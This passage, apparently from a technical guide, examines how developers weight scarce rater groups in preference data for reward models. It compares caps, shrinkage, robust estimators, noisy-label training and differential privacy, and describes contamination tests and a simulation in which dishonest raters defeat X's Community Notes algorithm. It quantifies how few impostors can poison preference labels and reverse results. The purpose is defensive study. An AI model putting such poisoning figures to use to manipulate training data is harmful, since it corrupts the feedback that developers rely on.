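The protection also weakens as more impostors join. With ten impostors, each of the 20 apparent members has a weight of 5.05, so a cap of 5 changes almost nothing and the impostors keep 5% of the total. If a cap stops affecting a group, the developer should check whether the new members are genuine before concluding that recruitment has succeeded.

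A cap also helps less on narrow topics. In the earlier example about the group's religion, it lowers two impostors' share of the topic's weight only from 24% to 19%. When one of the ten heavily weighted raters judges a comparison alongside two ordinary raters, the cap lowers that rater's share from 85% to 73%. A tighter limit within a topic would require either a separate cap for each topic or a training method, such as clipping, that restricts how far any one rater can move the model.

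### Merging small groups

A developer can avoid extreme weights by combining very small groups with others. DeBell and Krosnick advise doing this for any category that contains less than about 5% of the sample. Under that rule, a group with 1% of the raters would not get its own weight.

Suppose a similar group, such as another denomination of the same religion, makes up another tenth of the population and supplies 90 of the 1,000 raters. If the developer merges the two groups, 100 raters stand for 20% of the population and each has a weight of 2. The scarce group's ten raters now hold 2% of the total weight, less than under a cap of 5, but the weight they lose goes to the similar group instead of to the whole majority. If 80% of the ten and 60% of the 90 prefer B, the merged group's figure is 62%. Three impostors who all choose A would lower that figure by about two points, compared with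 18 points for the scarce group's own figure.

Elliott's *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming* shows that capping several groups at the same weight in effect merges them, because it assumes that they share one average opinion. Elliott instead averages the results over every way of merging groups with adjacent weights, and mergers that fit the data better count more. But groups with similar weights may have different opinions. Two religious minorities, for example, might be equally scarce among raters and disagree about most questions of doctrine. A developer should therefore choose which groups to merge by how similarly their members answer.

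### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

Merging is all or nothing. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, combines groups by degrees, relying on a group's own answers where there are many and on similar groups where there are few. Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, describe how they used it on a poll of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election:

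1. They divided the electorate into cells, one for every combination of sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and previous vote. There were 176,256 cells, many more than any poll could fill.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts each cell's answer by adding up an effect for each attribute. The model assumes that the effects of, say, the four age groups come from a common distribution, so an effect supported by few respondents stays close to the average.
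3. They multiplied each cell's predicted answer by its share of the electorate and added up the results.

The Xbox respondents were 93% male, and 65% of all respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. The raw answers implied a landslide for Mitt Romney. On the day before the election, the MRP estimate was within 0.6 points of Barack Obama's actual share. Raking the same data gave a more plausible result than the raw answers but seemed to overstate Obama's support.

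The poll had nearly 350,000 participants and asked about a choice that party loyalty predicts well. Anyone with an Xbox account could take part, so participants gained nothing by using a false identity. The result shows that MRP can correct a very unbalanced sample of mostly honest people, but it doesn't show that MRP can correct for fraud.

The simplest version of the calculation in the second step shows how it limits a few raters' influence. Chen and colleagues give the estimate for a group with $n$ members as

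$$\hat\mu_g = \lambda\,\bar y_g + (1-\lambda)\,\bar y, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

Here $\bar y_g$ is the average answer of the group's own raters and $\bar y$ is the average it is combined with. The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much people within a group disagree, and $\tau^2$ measures how much the groups' true averages differ. Statisticians call the pull towards $\bar y$ shrinkage.

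If $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, roughly the variance when people split 72 to 28, and groups typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, so $\tau^2 = 0.01$, then the ratio $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 20. This has the same effect as adding 20 raters with average opinions to the group. For a group with ten real members, $\lambda = 10/30$, so their own answers get a third of the weight in the group's estimate.

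### Impostors and honest disagreement

Suppose eight of the ten genuine members prefer B, compared with 30% of everyone else. The group's shrunken estimate is $\tfrac13 \times 80 + \tfrac23 \times 30$, or 47%. If three impostors join and all choose A, the raw figure falls from 80% to 62%, but the shrunken estimate falls only from 47% to 42%. The next table compares the remedies on the assumption that the ten members exactly represent their whole group, which makes B's true share of the population 35%.

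| Method | Group's support for B, no impostors | With three impostors | B's overall share, no impostors | With three impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 80% | 62% | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Cap of 5 | 80% | 62% | 32.6% | 32.1% |
| Shrinkage | 47% | 42% | 31.7% | 31.2% |
| Equal weights | 80% | 62% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

Shrinkage reduces the damage to the group's figure from 18 points to about four. But it reduces a real difference of 50 points to 17, and makes a group that clearly prefers B appear to narrowly prefer A. Neither the formula nor an influence score distinguishes a sincere minority from a dishonest one.

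It also protects less as the number of impostors grows. With a hundred of them, the group appears to have 110 members and $\lambda$ rises to 0.85, so the estimate follows the impostors' answers closely.

Whether shrinkage improves accuracy depends on how unusual the group is. With the values above and honest raters, it reduces the expected error if the group's true opinion is within 20 points of the average it is combined with, and increases the error beyond that. Chen and colleagues warn of such "over-smoothing" when answers are strongly related to the weights. Using the average of similar groups helps. If they average 60% support for B, the estimate rises from 47% to 67%, much closer to the truth.

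Finding those similar groups is difficult. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a Twitter survey of 4,364 women about whether they kept their surnames when they married. The estimated US share who did was 29% with MRP and 26% with raking, compared with 46% in the raw data. The MRP estimate was less variable, but it misrepresented some combinations of education and decade of marriage because the model added the two effects without allowing for an interaction between them. A scarce group defined by a combination of attributes, such as young rural Catholics, could be misrepresented in the same way.

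MRP doesn't assign weights, so reviewers have no list to inspect, but they can calculate the weight it implicitly gives each person, as Giordano and colleagues do in the same paper. This implicit weight is how much the final estimate changes when that person's answer changes slightly. Some of the raking weights exceeded 30, while the implicit MRP weights were mostly close to zero and many were negative. *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting* similarly argues that MRP would have reduced the influence of the 19-year-old in the USC poll without eliminating it.

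### Applying shrinkage to a reward model

Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) needs a new model for each question, which would be impractical for comparisons that each have only a few raters. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* adds that MRP doesn't produce a single set of weights for all outcomes and can extrapolate unchecked beyond the data. A developer could instead train one reward model with a shared score and a small adjustment for each group, penalise large adjustments that few labels support, and average the groups' scores, weighted by each group's share of the population.

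The closest test on human feedback shrinks results for individual raters rather than groups. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) used 1,394 PRISM participants who had scored answers from 0 to 100. Some people give higher scores than others or use more of the scale, so the study fitted a correction for each rater and pulled it towards the average correction. This reduced the error in predicting people's scores by 8.6% compared with one correction for everyone. Separate corrections without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%, so shrinkage itself added little. It didn't change how often the model ranked two answers correctly.

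Raj also found that demographics explained very little of the variation in how raters used the scale. Of six attributes, only gender had a statistically significant effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation. Preferences may follow demographics more closely than scoring habits do, but a developer shouldn't assume that people of the same age or region are good substitutes for one another.

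Another option is to pool ratings across topics. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) groups language model conversations by topic and uses shrinkage to estimate quality on topics with few ratings. This could stabilise scores on a rarely judged topic, but the estimates would draw on topics where the majority supplied most of the labels. Neither study included impostors.

### Whether this restores underrepresentation

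The obvious objection to all these methods is that they reduce the ten raters' influence for the same reason the developer gave them extra weight, which is that the pool has too few people like them. The lost influence goes to better-represented groups, so the bias is always towards those groups' opinions.

The usual reply is that ten people's answers don't reliably represent the group either. If eight of ten honest raters prefer B, true support in the group could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If half the apparent members are impostors, full weight amplifies the impostors' answers as much as those of real members.

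This is a good reason not to treat the ten raters' answers as the group's view, but the estimate with shrinkage isn't necessarily the group's view either, since two-thirds of it came from other people. How much this matters depends on the raters' role. If they supply evidence about what a population thinks, borrowing from others is legitimate when it makes the prediction more accurate. If they have the authority that Coyne compares to a small legislature's, shrinkage is like letting the neighbours cast most of a group's votes, and greater accuracy doesn't justify it.

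### Choosing among the remedies

A reviewer can work through four options in order, topic by topic, counting only raters whose membership the developer has verified.

1. Recruit more members if the topic directly concerns the group, or if the developer claims to represent it, and fewer than 30 verified members have judged the topic. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) set the same minimum when choosing groups for one of its experiments. It is a convention, not a guarantee, because 30 people still leave a margin of error of about 18 points.
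2. Use a cap if recruitment isn't possible and the developer needs only an overall result. The limit should come from the largest share of the total that any one person may hold. In a pool of 1,000, a limit of 0.5% means a cap of about 5. The developer should report how much of its intended share the group has lost.
3. Use shrinkage if the developer needs an estimate for the group and can show that the proposed comparison groups gave similar answers on other questions. It should repeat the calculation with a larger and a smaller $\tau$, because that value largely determines the result.
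4. Report the group's preference as too uncertain to use if the raw and shrunken estimates favour different answers, or if removing the unverified members would reverse the result.

In the example, the raw estimate puts the group's support for B at 80% and the shrunken estimate puts it at 47%, so the developer should report that the group's preference is too uncertain to determine. It can still train on the ten raters' labels with capped weights, but it shouldn't claim that the model reflects what the group wants on that question. Pew does a milder version of this by publishing a margin of error for each age group. In its 2026 survey, the margin was 4.2 points for adults under 30 and 1.4 points for the whole sample.

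The developer should choose the cap or the value of $\tau$ before seeing which answer wins, so that it can't pick the setting that gives the result it prefers. DeBell and Krosnick also advise keeping the original weights and documenting exactly how they were trimmed. With both sets of weights, a reviewer can recalculate the result without the cap and see whether the cap changed which answer won.

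## Learning methods that limit one rater's effect

A weight cap limits a rater's influence regardless of their answers, while a robust estimator limits how far unusual answers can move the result, so only raters who give extreme answers lose some influence. This works well against a small number of corrupted labels. But honest members of a scarce group also give unusual answers, and in the main example some robust estimators cancel the representativeness weights almost completely. Using them within each group is safer, as long as genuine members outnumber impostors there.

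### Four ways to average weighted scores

Suppose 21 raters score one answer on a scale with no upper limit. Twenty are ordinary raters, and four of them give each of the scores 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. The last rater belongs to the scarce group and has the weight of eleven ordinary raters, or 35% of the total.

The weighted mean uses every score in full. A trimmed mean first discards a fixed share of the weight at each end, here 20%. The weighted median is the score with half the weight on either side. Huber loss is a compromise between the mean and the median. It chooses the estimate $z$ that minimises $\sum_i w_i\,\rho(x_i - z)$, where $x_i$ is a rater's score and

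$$\rho(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le c \\ c|u| - \tfrac12 c^2 & \text{if } |u| > c. \end{cases}$$

A rater's influence on the estimate grows with the distance between their score and the estimate, up to a distance of $c$, and stays constant beyond that. The table uses $c = 10$.

| Method | Heavy rater gives 60 | Gives 100 | Gives 1,000 | Gives 100, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
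| Mean | 60 | 74 | 394 | 62 |
| Trimmed mean | 60 | 73 | 305 | 61 |
| Huber loss | 60 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 60.6 |
| Median | 60 | 65 | 65 | 60 |

The breakdown point is the share of bad data at which an estimate can move arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean, since one rater with any weight can produce any result. It is 20% for this trimmed mean and 50% for the median and Huber loss. When raters have unequal weights, these percentages are shares of the total weight rather than of the number of raters. The heavy rater, with 35% of the weight, can therefore break the trimmed mean but not the median or Huber loss.

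The median looks less secure when we count people instead of weight. Breaking it would take 16 ordinary raters, or the heavy rater and five ordinary ones. If a second heavy rater joined, those two of the 22 raters would hold 52% of the weight and could set the median wherever they liked. A developer who reports a breakdown point should therefore also report the smallest number of people who together hold that much weight.

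### Two ways a median can fail

A median over the whole pool is hard to manipulate partly because it ignores most of the information in raters' answers. Suppose the 990 majority raters all answer 80, and the ten members of the scarce group answer 10, 12, 14 and so on up to 28. If each of the ten has a weight of 10, the weighted mean is 74.4. The median is 80 whether their weight is 1 or 10, and it would still be 80 if they all answered zero. To change it, each of the ten would need a weight of at least 99.

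The developer could take the median within the group instead, which is 19. Three impostors who answer 100 raise the group's mean to 38 but its median only to 22. Even nine impostors can't push the median above 28, the highest score from a genuine member. With ten impostors, as many as there are genuine members, the median can lie anywhere between 28 and 100, and with eleven it is 100.

On narrow topics, far fewer impostors can corrupt the median. If only six of the group's raters have judged answers about its religion, three impostors among them are enough.

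### Lipschitz resilience

A breakdown point describes what happens when many people are dishonest, but not how much one person can do. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, study systems where people score a few items each out of a very large number, and some items may have no honest voters at all. They propose a property called Lipschitz resilience. A voting method has it, with limit $L$, if removing any voter $n$ changes the score of every item $a$ by at most $L$:

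$$\big|\text{score}_a(\text{all voters}) - \text{score}_a(\text{all except } n)\big| \le L.$$

Several malicious voters together can then move a score by at most $L$ times their number.

The mean fails this test because one voter can move it any distance. The median also fails, however many people vote. Suppose half the voters give an item 0, the other half give it $2L$, and ties go to the lower score. One more voter who gives $2L$ moves the median from 0 to $2L$, which is twice the limit $L$.

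Allouah and colleagues therefore change the median slightly. With a weight $w_n$ and a score $\theta_n$ for each voter, their quadratically regularised median is

$$\arg\min_z \; \frac{z^2}{2L} + \sum_n w_n\,|z - \theta_n|.$$

The sum alone would give the ordinary weighted median. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the result towards zero with force $z/L$. Each voter pulls towards their own score with a force of at most $w_n$, however extreme that score is. When a voter leaves, the forces are out of balance by at most $w_n$. The spring's force changes by $1/L$ for each unit of movement, so a move of $L w_n$ is always enough to restore the balance, and the other voters' pulls can only shorten it.

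The proof also covers unequal voting rights. If the weights change from $w$ to $w'$, no score moves by more than $L \sum_n |w_n - w'_n|$, so the limit on a rater's effect is proportional to their weight. In the pool of 1,000, the limit is $0.9L$ for an ordinary rater and $10L$ for each of the ten. If three impostors join the group, removing them without changing anyone else's weight can move a score by up to $23L$. If the developer also recalculates the weights, the limit rises to about $49L$ because the genuine members' weights change too.

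The method was designed for voting, and its designers did not test it in a reward model. There, it would make most sense to apply it to the score gap between two answers, where zero means no preference. With $L = 0.1$, an ordinary rater who alone judges a comparison can produce a gap of at most 0.09, which predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 52% of the time. One of the ten heavily weighted raters can produce a gap of 1, which predicts 73%. If a hundred ordinary raters all put the gap at 2, a single heavily weighted impostor can't move it.

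Limiting each rater's effect also reduces the effect of small groups of honest raters. With the same limit, it takes 22 ordinary raters who agree on a gap of 2 to produce that gap, and ten would produce only 0.9. Allouah and colleagues prove that their full voting system recovers preferences that everyone shares once enough people have scored each item, but the number of people their proof requires is proportional to $1/L$, so halving any one voter's effect doubles that number.

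They also describe a clipped mean that loses less information. It moves outlying scores to the edge of an interval around the regularised median, and the interval widens as more people vote. If all scores lie between −5 and 5 and $L = 0.1$, the result equals the ordinary mean once 400 people have voted. In simulations with 150 honest voters and 300 items, a limit of 0.1 made the full system slightly less accurate when everyone was honest but considerably more accurate when some voters were malicious.

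### Raters who exaggerate

A rater with limited influence may still gain by lying. In a two-rater example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, we can suppose that one rater values only detail in an answer and the other only warmth. Policy A gives each rater half a unit of what they value. Policy B gives the first rater three-quarters of a unit and the second nothing. A method that maximises total benefit chooses A, by 1 to 0.75. But if the first rater labels as though they dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A appears to be worth nothing to them. Its total falls to 0.5, and the method chooses B.

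Strategyproof methods remove this incentive, but they can greatly reduce the average benefit to raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average benefit. The proof treats the choice of a policy as an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can choose among three or more options must always follow one particular voter. Suppose every rater has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all of them like the same second choice nearly as much. Following one rater gives a total benefit of about 1, while the second choice gives about $k$. For 1,000 raters, the ratio is 0.1%. Real raters rarely disagree in this pattern, so the result limits what a strategyproof method can guarantee but doesn't predict how well one will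 perform in practice.

To get round the limit, the same researchers accept a small incentive to lie and add assumptions about the problem. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's labels, with a number for how much that rater values each feature of an answer.
2. Calculate the range of values that is consistent with the labels.
3. For each feature, find the medians that could result if every rater's true value lies somewhere in their range.
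4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of those medians.

If a policy can adjust each feature separately, only the sign of each median matters, because the best policy maximizes each feature the median rater likes and minimizes each one they dislike. Exaggerating a preference doesn't change its sign, and reversing it can only push the median away from what the rater wants. Some incentive to lie remains because the developer has to estimate each rater's values from a limited number of labels.

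The assumptions are demanding. Rewards must be a weighted sum of known features, each rater's comparisons must cover the full range of possible policies, and policies must be able to combine the features freely. The last assumption would be hard to meet with language models, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. The guaranteed limit on lost benefit also includes a term of $k\sqrt{d/n}$, for $k$ raters, $d$ features and $n$ labels per rater. With 1,000 raters and ten features, reducing that term to one would take ten million labels from each rater, ignoring constants. The method may do better than its guarantee, but the paper reports no experiments.

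The analysis also gives every rater equal weight and assumes that the raters represent the population. A developer could use a weighted median instead. If the weights are fixed, raters should still do best by labelling honestly, because a rater with eleven times the weight is like eleven people who always agree. This extension is an inference, and it doesn't cover the lie that matters most here, which is falsely claiming to belong to the scarce group. A person who does this gains influence even if they report all their preferences honestly.

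The median can also differ from the average that the method is meant to maximise, however many raters there are. If 90% of raters value a feature at +0.1 and 10% value it at −2, the average is −0.11 but the median is +0.1. The convergence proof relies on the median approaching the average as raters are added, which happens when preferences are spread evenly around the average but not when a minority feels strongly.

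### Training on labels that may be wrong

Other researchers leave raters' motives aside and treat some of the labels as errors. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction $\delta_i$ to the Bradley–Terry model for each label $i$. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \big[-\log \sigma(\text{gap}_i + \delta_i) + \eta\,|\delta_i|\big],$$

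where $\text{gap}_i$ is how much higher the model scores the answer that the rater preferred. The penalty $\eta$, between 0 and 1, keeps most corrections at zero. For a given gap, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\{\log(1/\eta - 1) - \text{gap}_i,\; 0\}.$$

When a label strongly contradicts the model, the method treats it as an outlier and applies a large correction. This caps the label's pull on the scores, normally $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, at $\eta$. The method therefore limits outlying labels roughly as Huber loss limits outlying scores.

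Bukharin and colleagues prove that if there are few enough outliers, the learned rewards are as accurate as those learned from clean data, up to a constant factor. However, the theorem uses a penalty equivalent to $\eta = 1$, where no label reaches the limit and every correction is zero. The guarantee therefore applies equally to ordinary training and doesn't show that the corrections help.

The experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on human preferences with a DPO version of the method, then had Claude 3 Sonnet compare its answers with the starting model's on 800 prompts. The robust version won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, against 59.9% and 57.7% for ordinary DPO. With 800 prompts, chance could explain part of a four-point difference. The method applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude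 agreed with these labels less often than with the rest, but they aren't necessarily wrong.

The protection was weaker against the most damaging mistakes. In a simulated running task, the researchers reversed about a quarter of the labels, choosing the pairs where the right answer was clearest. Ordinary training reached 9% of the performance possible with a perfect reward, compared with 21% for the robust method.

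*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who can inspect the dataset and change any fraction $f$ of the comparisons, including the answers. Part of the paper's defence is trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the reward model, keeps the share $1-f$ of labels that are most probable under the model, refits it to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

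If the comparisons vary enough in every feature, the resulting policy's loss grows almost in proportion to $f$, the fraction of comparisons that are corrupted. Under weaker assumptions it grows with $\sqrt f$, so 1% corruption could cause a loss on the order of 10% instead of 1%. These guarantees are weakest where data are sparse, such as on a topic that few raters have judged. The researchers tested the method in a simulated grid world and left language models to future work.

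A third approach estimates how often labels are wrong and corrects for it on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability $f$ of being reversed. If $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on a label and $\ell'$ the loss on the opposite label, their corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-f)\,\ell - f\,\ell'}{1-2f}.$$

The corrected loss, averaged over the random reversals, equals the loss on the true labels. However, the correction increases the error by a factor of $1/(1-2f)$, where $f$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. An older method, label smoothing, adds the second term instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident in every preference. In tests on film reviews and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the corrected loss performed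 better than smoothing or ordinary DPO when the researchers added random errors. The correction also works for reward models, but it assumes that labels are reversed at random, which is false when an attacker chooses which ones to reverse.

Later work relaxes that assumption or discounts improbable labels more heavily. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the probability of a reversal differ between examples, which fits impostors better because their errors are concentrated in one group. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that the case where mistakes are more common in one direction reduces to the simpler symmetric case. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the theory to several interacting agents.

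Of these later methods, Hölder-DPO is the most relevant to language models. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that in ordinary DPO, label smoothing and the corrected loss, a reversed label's influence has an upper limit but never fades to zero, however improbable the label is. Hölder-DPO multiplies each label's effect on training by $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the label and $\gamma$ is a positive setting. With $\gamma = 1$, a label with a probability of 1% keeps a hundredth of its effect.

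The trained model can then rank labels by how likely they are to be mistakes. Fujisawa and colleagues used it to find what they consider substantial noise in Anthropic's data, and removing the suspected mistakes improved several training methods. But they assume that a single correct model exists and that it assigns wrong labels a very low probability. Under that assumption, honest labels from a rater with rare preferences count as mistakes.

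### Clipping each rater's gradient, and differential privacy

A developer can also limit each rater's influence during training, without judging which labels are wrong. In per-rater clipping, the developer sums the gradients from all of a rater's labels in the batch at each step and, if the sum's length exceeds a limit $C$, scales it down to $C$. This limits a rater's effect on that step, even if they supply hundreds of labels that all push the model the same way. They can still push in the same direction at every step, so clipping alone doesn't guarantee much about the finished model.

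The order of clipping and weighting changes the limit on how much one rater can contribute. If the developer clips each rater's contribution to at most $C$ and then applies the weights, a rater with a weight of 10 can contribute up to $10C$. If the developer applies the weights first, no rater can contribute more than $C$, so a heavily weighted rater loses some or all of their extra influence.

Differential privacy does give a guarantee about the finished result. A randomised method has this property, with parameter $\epsilon$, if including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\epsilon$. The purpose is to stop outsiders from working out what someone contributed, but the same limit restricts what a dishonest person can achieve. Developers usually get it in training by clipping gradients and adding random noise. Allouah and colleagues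 add noise to their finished voting scores, with a scale of

$$\frac{L \times \text{largest weight}}{\epsilon}.$$

With $L = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the noise scale is 0.1 if all weights are 1 but 1.0 in the main example. The ten heavily weighted raters make every score ten times noisier, including scores on topics that none of them judged. A weight cap of 5 would halve the noise. If the developer kept the scale at 0.1 instead, the factor for each of the ten would rise from $e^1$, or 2.7, to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which is no protection in practice. The most influential raters, who are often also the easiest to identify, would then have the least privacy.

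For any three raters who work together, $\epsilon$ is three times as large. The $\epsilon$ values also add up across scores, so limiting any rater who can affect 100 scores takes far more noise than the formula gives for one score.

### Why robust methods silence minorities

The next table applies these methods to the earlier comparison in which the ten members of the scarce group honestly prefer answer B and the other 990 raters prefer A.

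| Method | Best-fitting gap in favour of A | Support for B that the gap implies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 2.2 | 10% |
| Label smoothing, assuming 5% errors | 1.8 | 14% |
| Corrected loss, assuming 5% errors | 2.8 | 5.6% |
| Corrected loss, assuming 10% errors | Unlimited | 0% |
| Outlier corrections, $\eta = 0.5$ | 2.8 | 5.6% |
| Outlier corrections, $\eta = 0.1$ | 4.5 | 1.1% |
| Clipping after weighting, $C = 1$ | 4.5 | 1.1% |
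| Trimming the least probable 1% of labels | Unlimited | 0% |
| No weights and no robust method | 4.6 | 1.0% |

Trimming 1% of the labels removes exactly the ten that the developer had chosen to amplify. With $\eta = 0.1$, the outlier corrections almost completely undo the weighting. Only label smoothing moves the result towards B, by making the model less certain about everything. In a real reward model, the size of the effect would depend on how the model generalises from other comparisons, but the direction would be the same wherever the group consistently disagrees with the majority.

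Better tuning can't solve this because, as with influence scores, identical labels and weights give the same result whether or not the raters are honest. If a method recovers the truth when impostors hold a given share of the weight, such as 10%, it must also ignore honest raters who hold that share and give the same labels.

The most useful evidence from outside the labels is which group each rater belongs to and how thoroughly the developer has checked it.

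### Robust estimates within groups

A developer who knows the groups can calculate a robust result within each one and weight the results by the groups' shares of the population. This compares members of the scarce group with each other rather than with the majority. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the majority gives an answer 80, genuine members of the scarce group give it between 10 and 28, and impostors give it 100. The correct overall score is 73.9.

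| Impostors | Weighted mean | Median over everyone | Median within groups, then weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.9 | 80 | 73.9 |
| 3 | 75.8 | 80 | 74.2 |
| 9 | 77.7 | 80 | 74.8 |
| 10 | 78.0 | 80 | 78.4 |
| 11 | 78.1 | 80 | 82.0 |

Taking the median within each group and then combining the medians is by far the most accurate method until a group has as many impostors as genuine members, after which it is the least accurate. It represents groups better than a single median over all raters, but it has a lower breakdown point. The single median withstands attackers with just under half the total weight, whereas ten impostors with 5% of the weight can corrupt the smallest group's median. If scores have no limits, those impostors can move the overall result any distance. Restricting scores to a range from 0 to 100 limits the damage to ten points, because the group has only a tenth of the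 influence on the overall result.

The developer shouldn't take a median of raw preference labels. When there are only two possible answers, the median is a majority vote, so a group that prefers B by eight to two would be treated the same as a unanimous one. Medians make more sense for scores fitted separately to each rater, but fitting those scores requires many labels per person.

The outlier corrections are an alternative that needs fewer labels, if the developer judges each label against a score fitted to the rater's own group. In the earlier example, where eight of the ten genuine members prefer B and three impostors choose A, the correction with $\eta = 0.5$ raises B's share from 62% to 69%, closer to the true 80%. But without impostors it gives 88%, because it also discounts the two genuine members who prefer A. Nobody in the work described here has tested this combination on a real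 reward model, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

Dividing the raters into groups recreates the problem on a smaller scale. A religious group may contain a reforming minority, for example, and a median within the group would leave out their views just as a median over everyone leaves out the group's. Dividing the raters further would protect the minority, but each new group would have fewer members, so it would take fewer impostors to control it.

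The method's reliability therefore depends on the evidence that genuine members are in the majority. If a developer has verified seven of ten apparent members, the other three can't move the group's median beyond the range of the seven. If it has verified only four, the remaining six could together decide the result. A median would then give the developer false confidence, and the developer would do better to cap the group's total weight while it checks or recruits more people.

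## Testing the pipeline with planted raters and repairing it after fraud

A developer that has verified only some raters in a scarce group can't calculate whether its screening, weighting and training would together withstand manipulation by the others. It can find out by planting simulated impostors in a copy of its data and retraining the model. In 2025, researchers ran a test like this on the system X uses to fact-check posts and found that a modest minority of dishonest raters could make it fail completely. If a developer later discovers real impostors, how much of the damage it can repair depends largely on the records it kept.

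### Planting impostors in one group

A contamination test measures how much a known amount of false data changes the finished model. The developer tests one group at a time to see which groups are vulnerable.

1. Hold back some comparisons that verified members of the group have judged, and keep every label on them out of training.
2. Add simulated raters who claim to belong to the group. Give each one as many comparisons as a real rater gets, and let them choose topics only if real raters can.
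3. Make them label most comparisons as a genuine member probably would, using a model trained on the group's labels. On one topic, make them pick the answer an attacker would want, either every time or in a set share of cases.
4. Recalculate the representativeness weights, apply any caps or robust methods, and retrain with the same random seeds as the clean model.
5. Repeat with different numbers of impostors, and with equal numbers of simulated raters who label honestly throughout.

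The added honest raters serve as a control, because any new rater lowers the others' weights and so changes the model slightly even if nobody lies. Testing 1, 3 and 10 impostors at three levels of consistency, with three seeds each, takes 27 runs. The controls add nine runs and the clean model adds three, for a total of 39. A developer could do all of them by refitting only the final layer, then fully retrain the cases closest to failure.

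Simple arithmetic gives a prediction to compare with the results. In the earlier example, 30 raters, six of them from the scarce group, judge answers about the group's religion. Suppose five of those six and six of the other 24 prefer answer B, and every impostor also judges this topic. The table shows B's share of the topic's weight.

| Impostors added to the group | Always choose A | Choose A 70% of the time | Choose at random |
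|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 | 60% | 63% | 65% |
| 3 | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| 10 | 30% | 45% | 54% |

Three impostors who label consistently are enough to reverse the result, but even ten who label carelessly are not. If the retrained model moves much less than this, other people's labels on similar prompts are probably diluting the attack. If it moves much more, the model may be generalising from the impostors' labels.

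The developer needs to measure accuracy on the group's held-out preferences separately from overall accuracy. If questions about the group's religion make up 1% of a general test set, getting every one of them wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### Deciding what counts as failure

The developer should set the threshold for failure before seeing the results. One reasonable rule is that the pipeline fails if any of these things happens with as many impostors as the screening might miss:

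- Accuracy on the group's held-out preferences is more than five points lower than in the honest control.
- The model reverses its ranking on most of the held-out comparisons about the targeted topic.
- The developer's checks flag more genuine members than impostors.

Five points is a judgement about acceptable harm, but the test set must also be large enough to detect a drop of that size. If two models disagree on 15% of 500 held-out labels, the margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about 3.4 points. The margin is wider when all 500 labels come from the same ten people.

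To estimate how many impostors screening might miss, the developer can send test accounts with false identities through its own recruitment process. If 4 of 20 get through, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 44%. A developer who expects ten attempts should therefore test the pipeline with at least four planted impostors, because the observed 20% rate predicts two but the upper end of the range predicts about four.

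### The Community Notes simulation

Community Notes lets volunteers on X attach short notes to posts that may be misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X doesn't just count the votes, because one political side could then outvote the other. Its algorithm instead models rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

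Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is the note's own helpfulness. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If only like-minded people support a note, the term $f_u f_n$ accounts for their support and $i_n$ stays low. The algorithm publishes a note only if $i_n$ is above 0.4 and $f_n$ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree.

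In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated data with 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. They had set each note's true helpfulness, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes exactly. They then made some raters dishonest by having them rate poor notes normally but reverse their ratings on notes helpful enough to publish.

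When about 12% of raters did this every time, the algorithm published only notes it should have rejected. When the dishonest raters reversed only about 70% of those ratings, it took more than 20% of raters to produce the same result.

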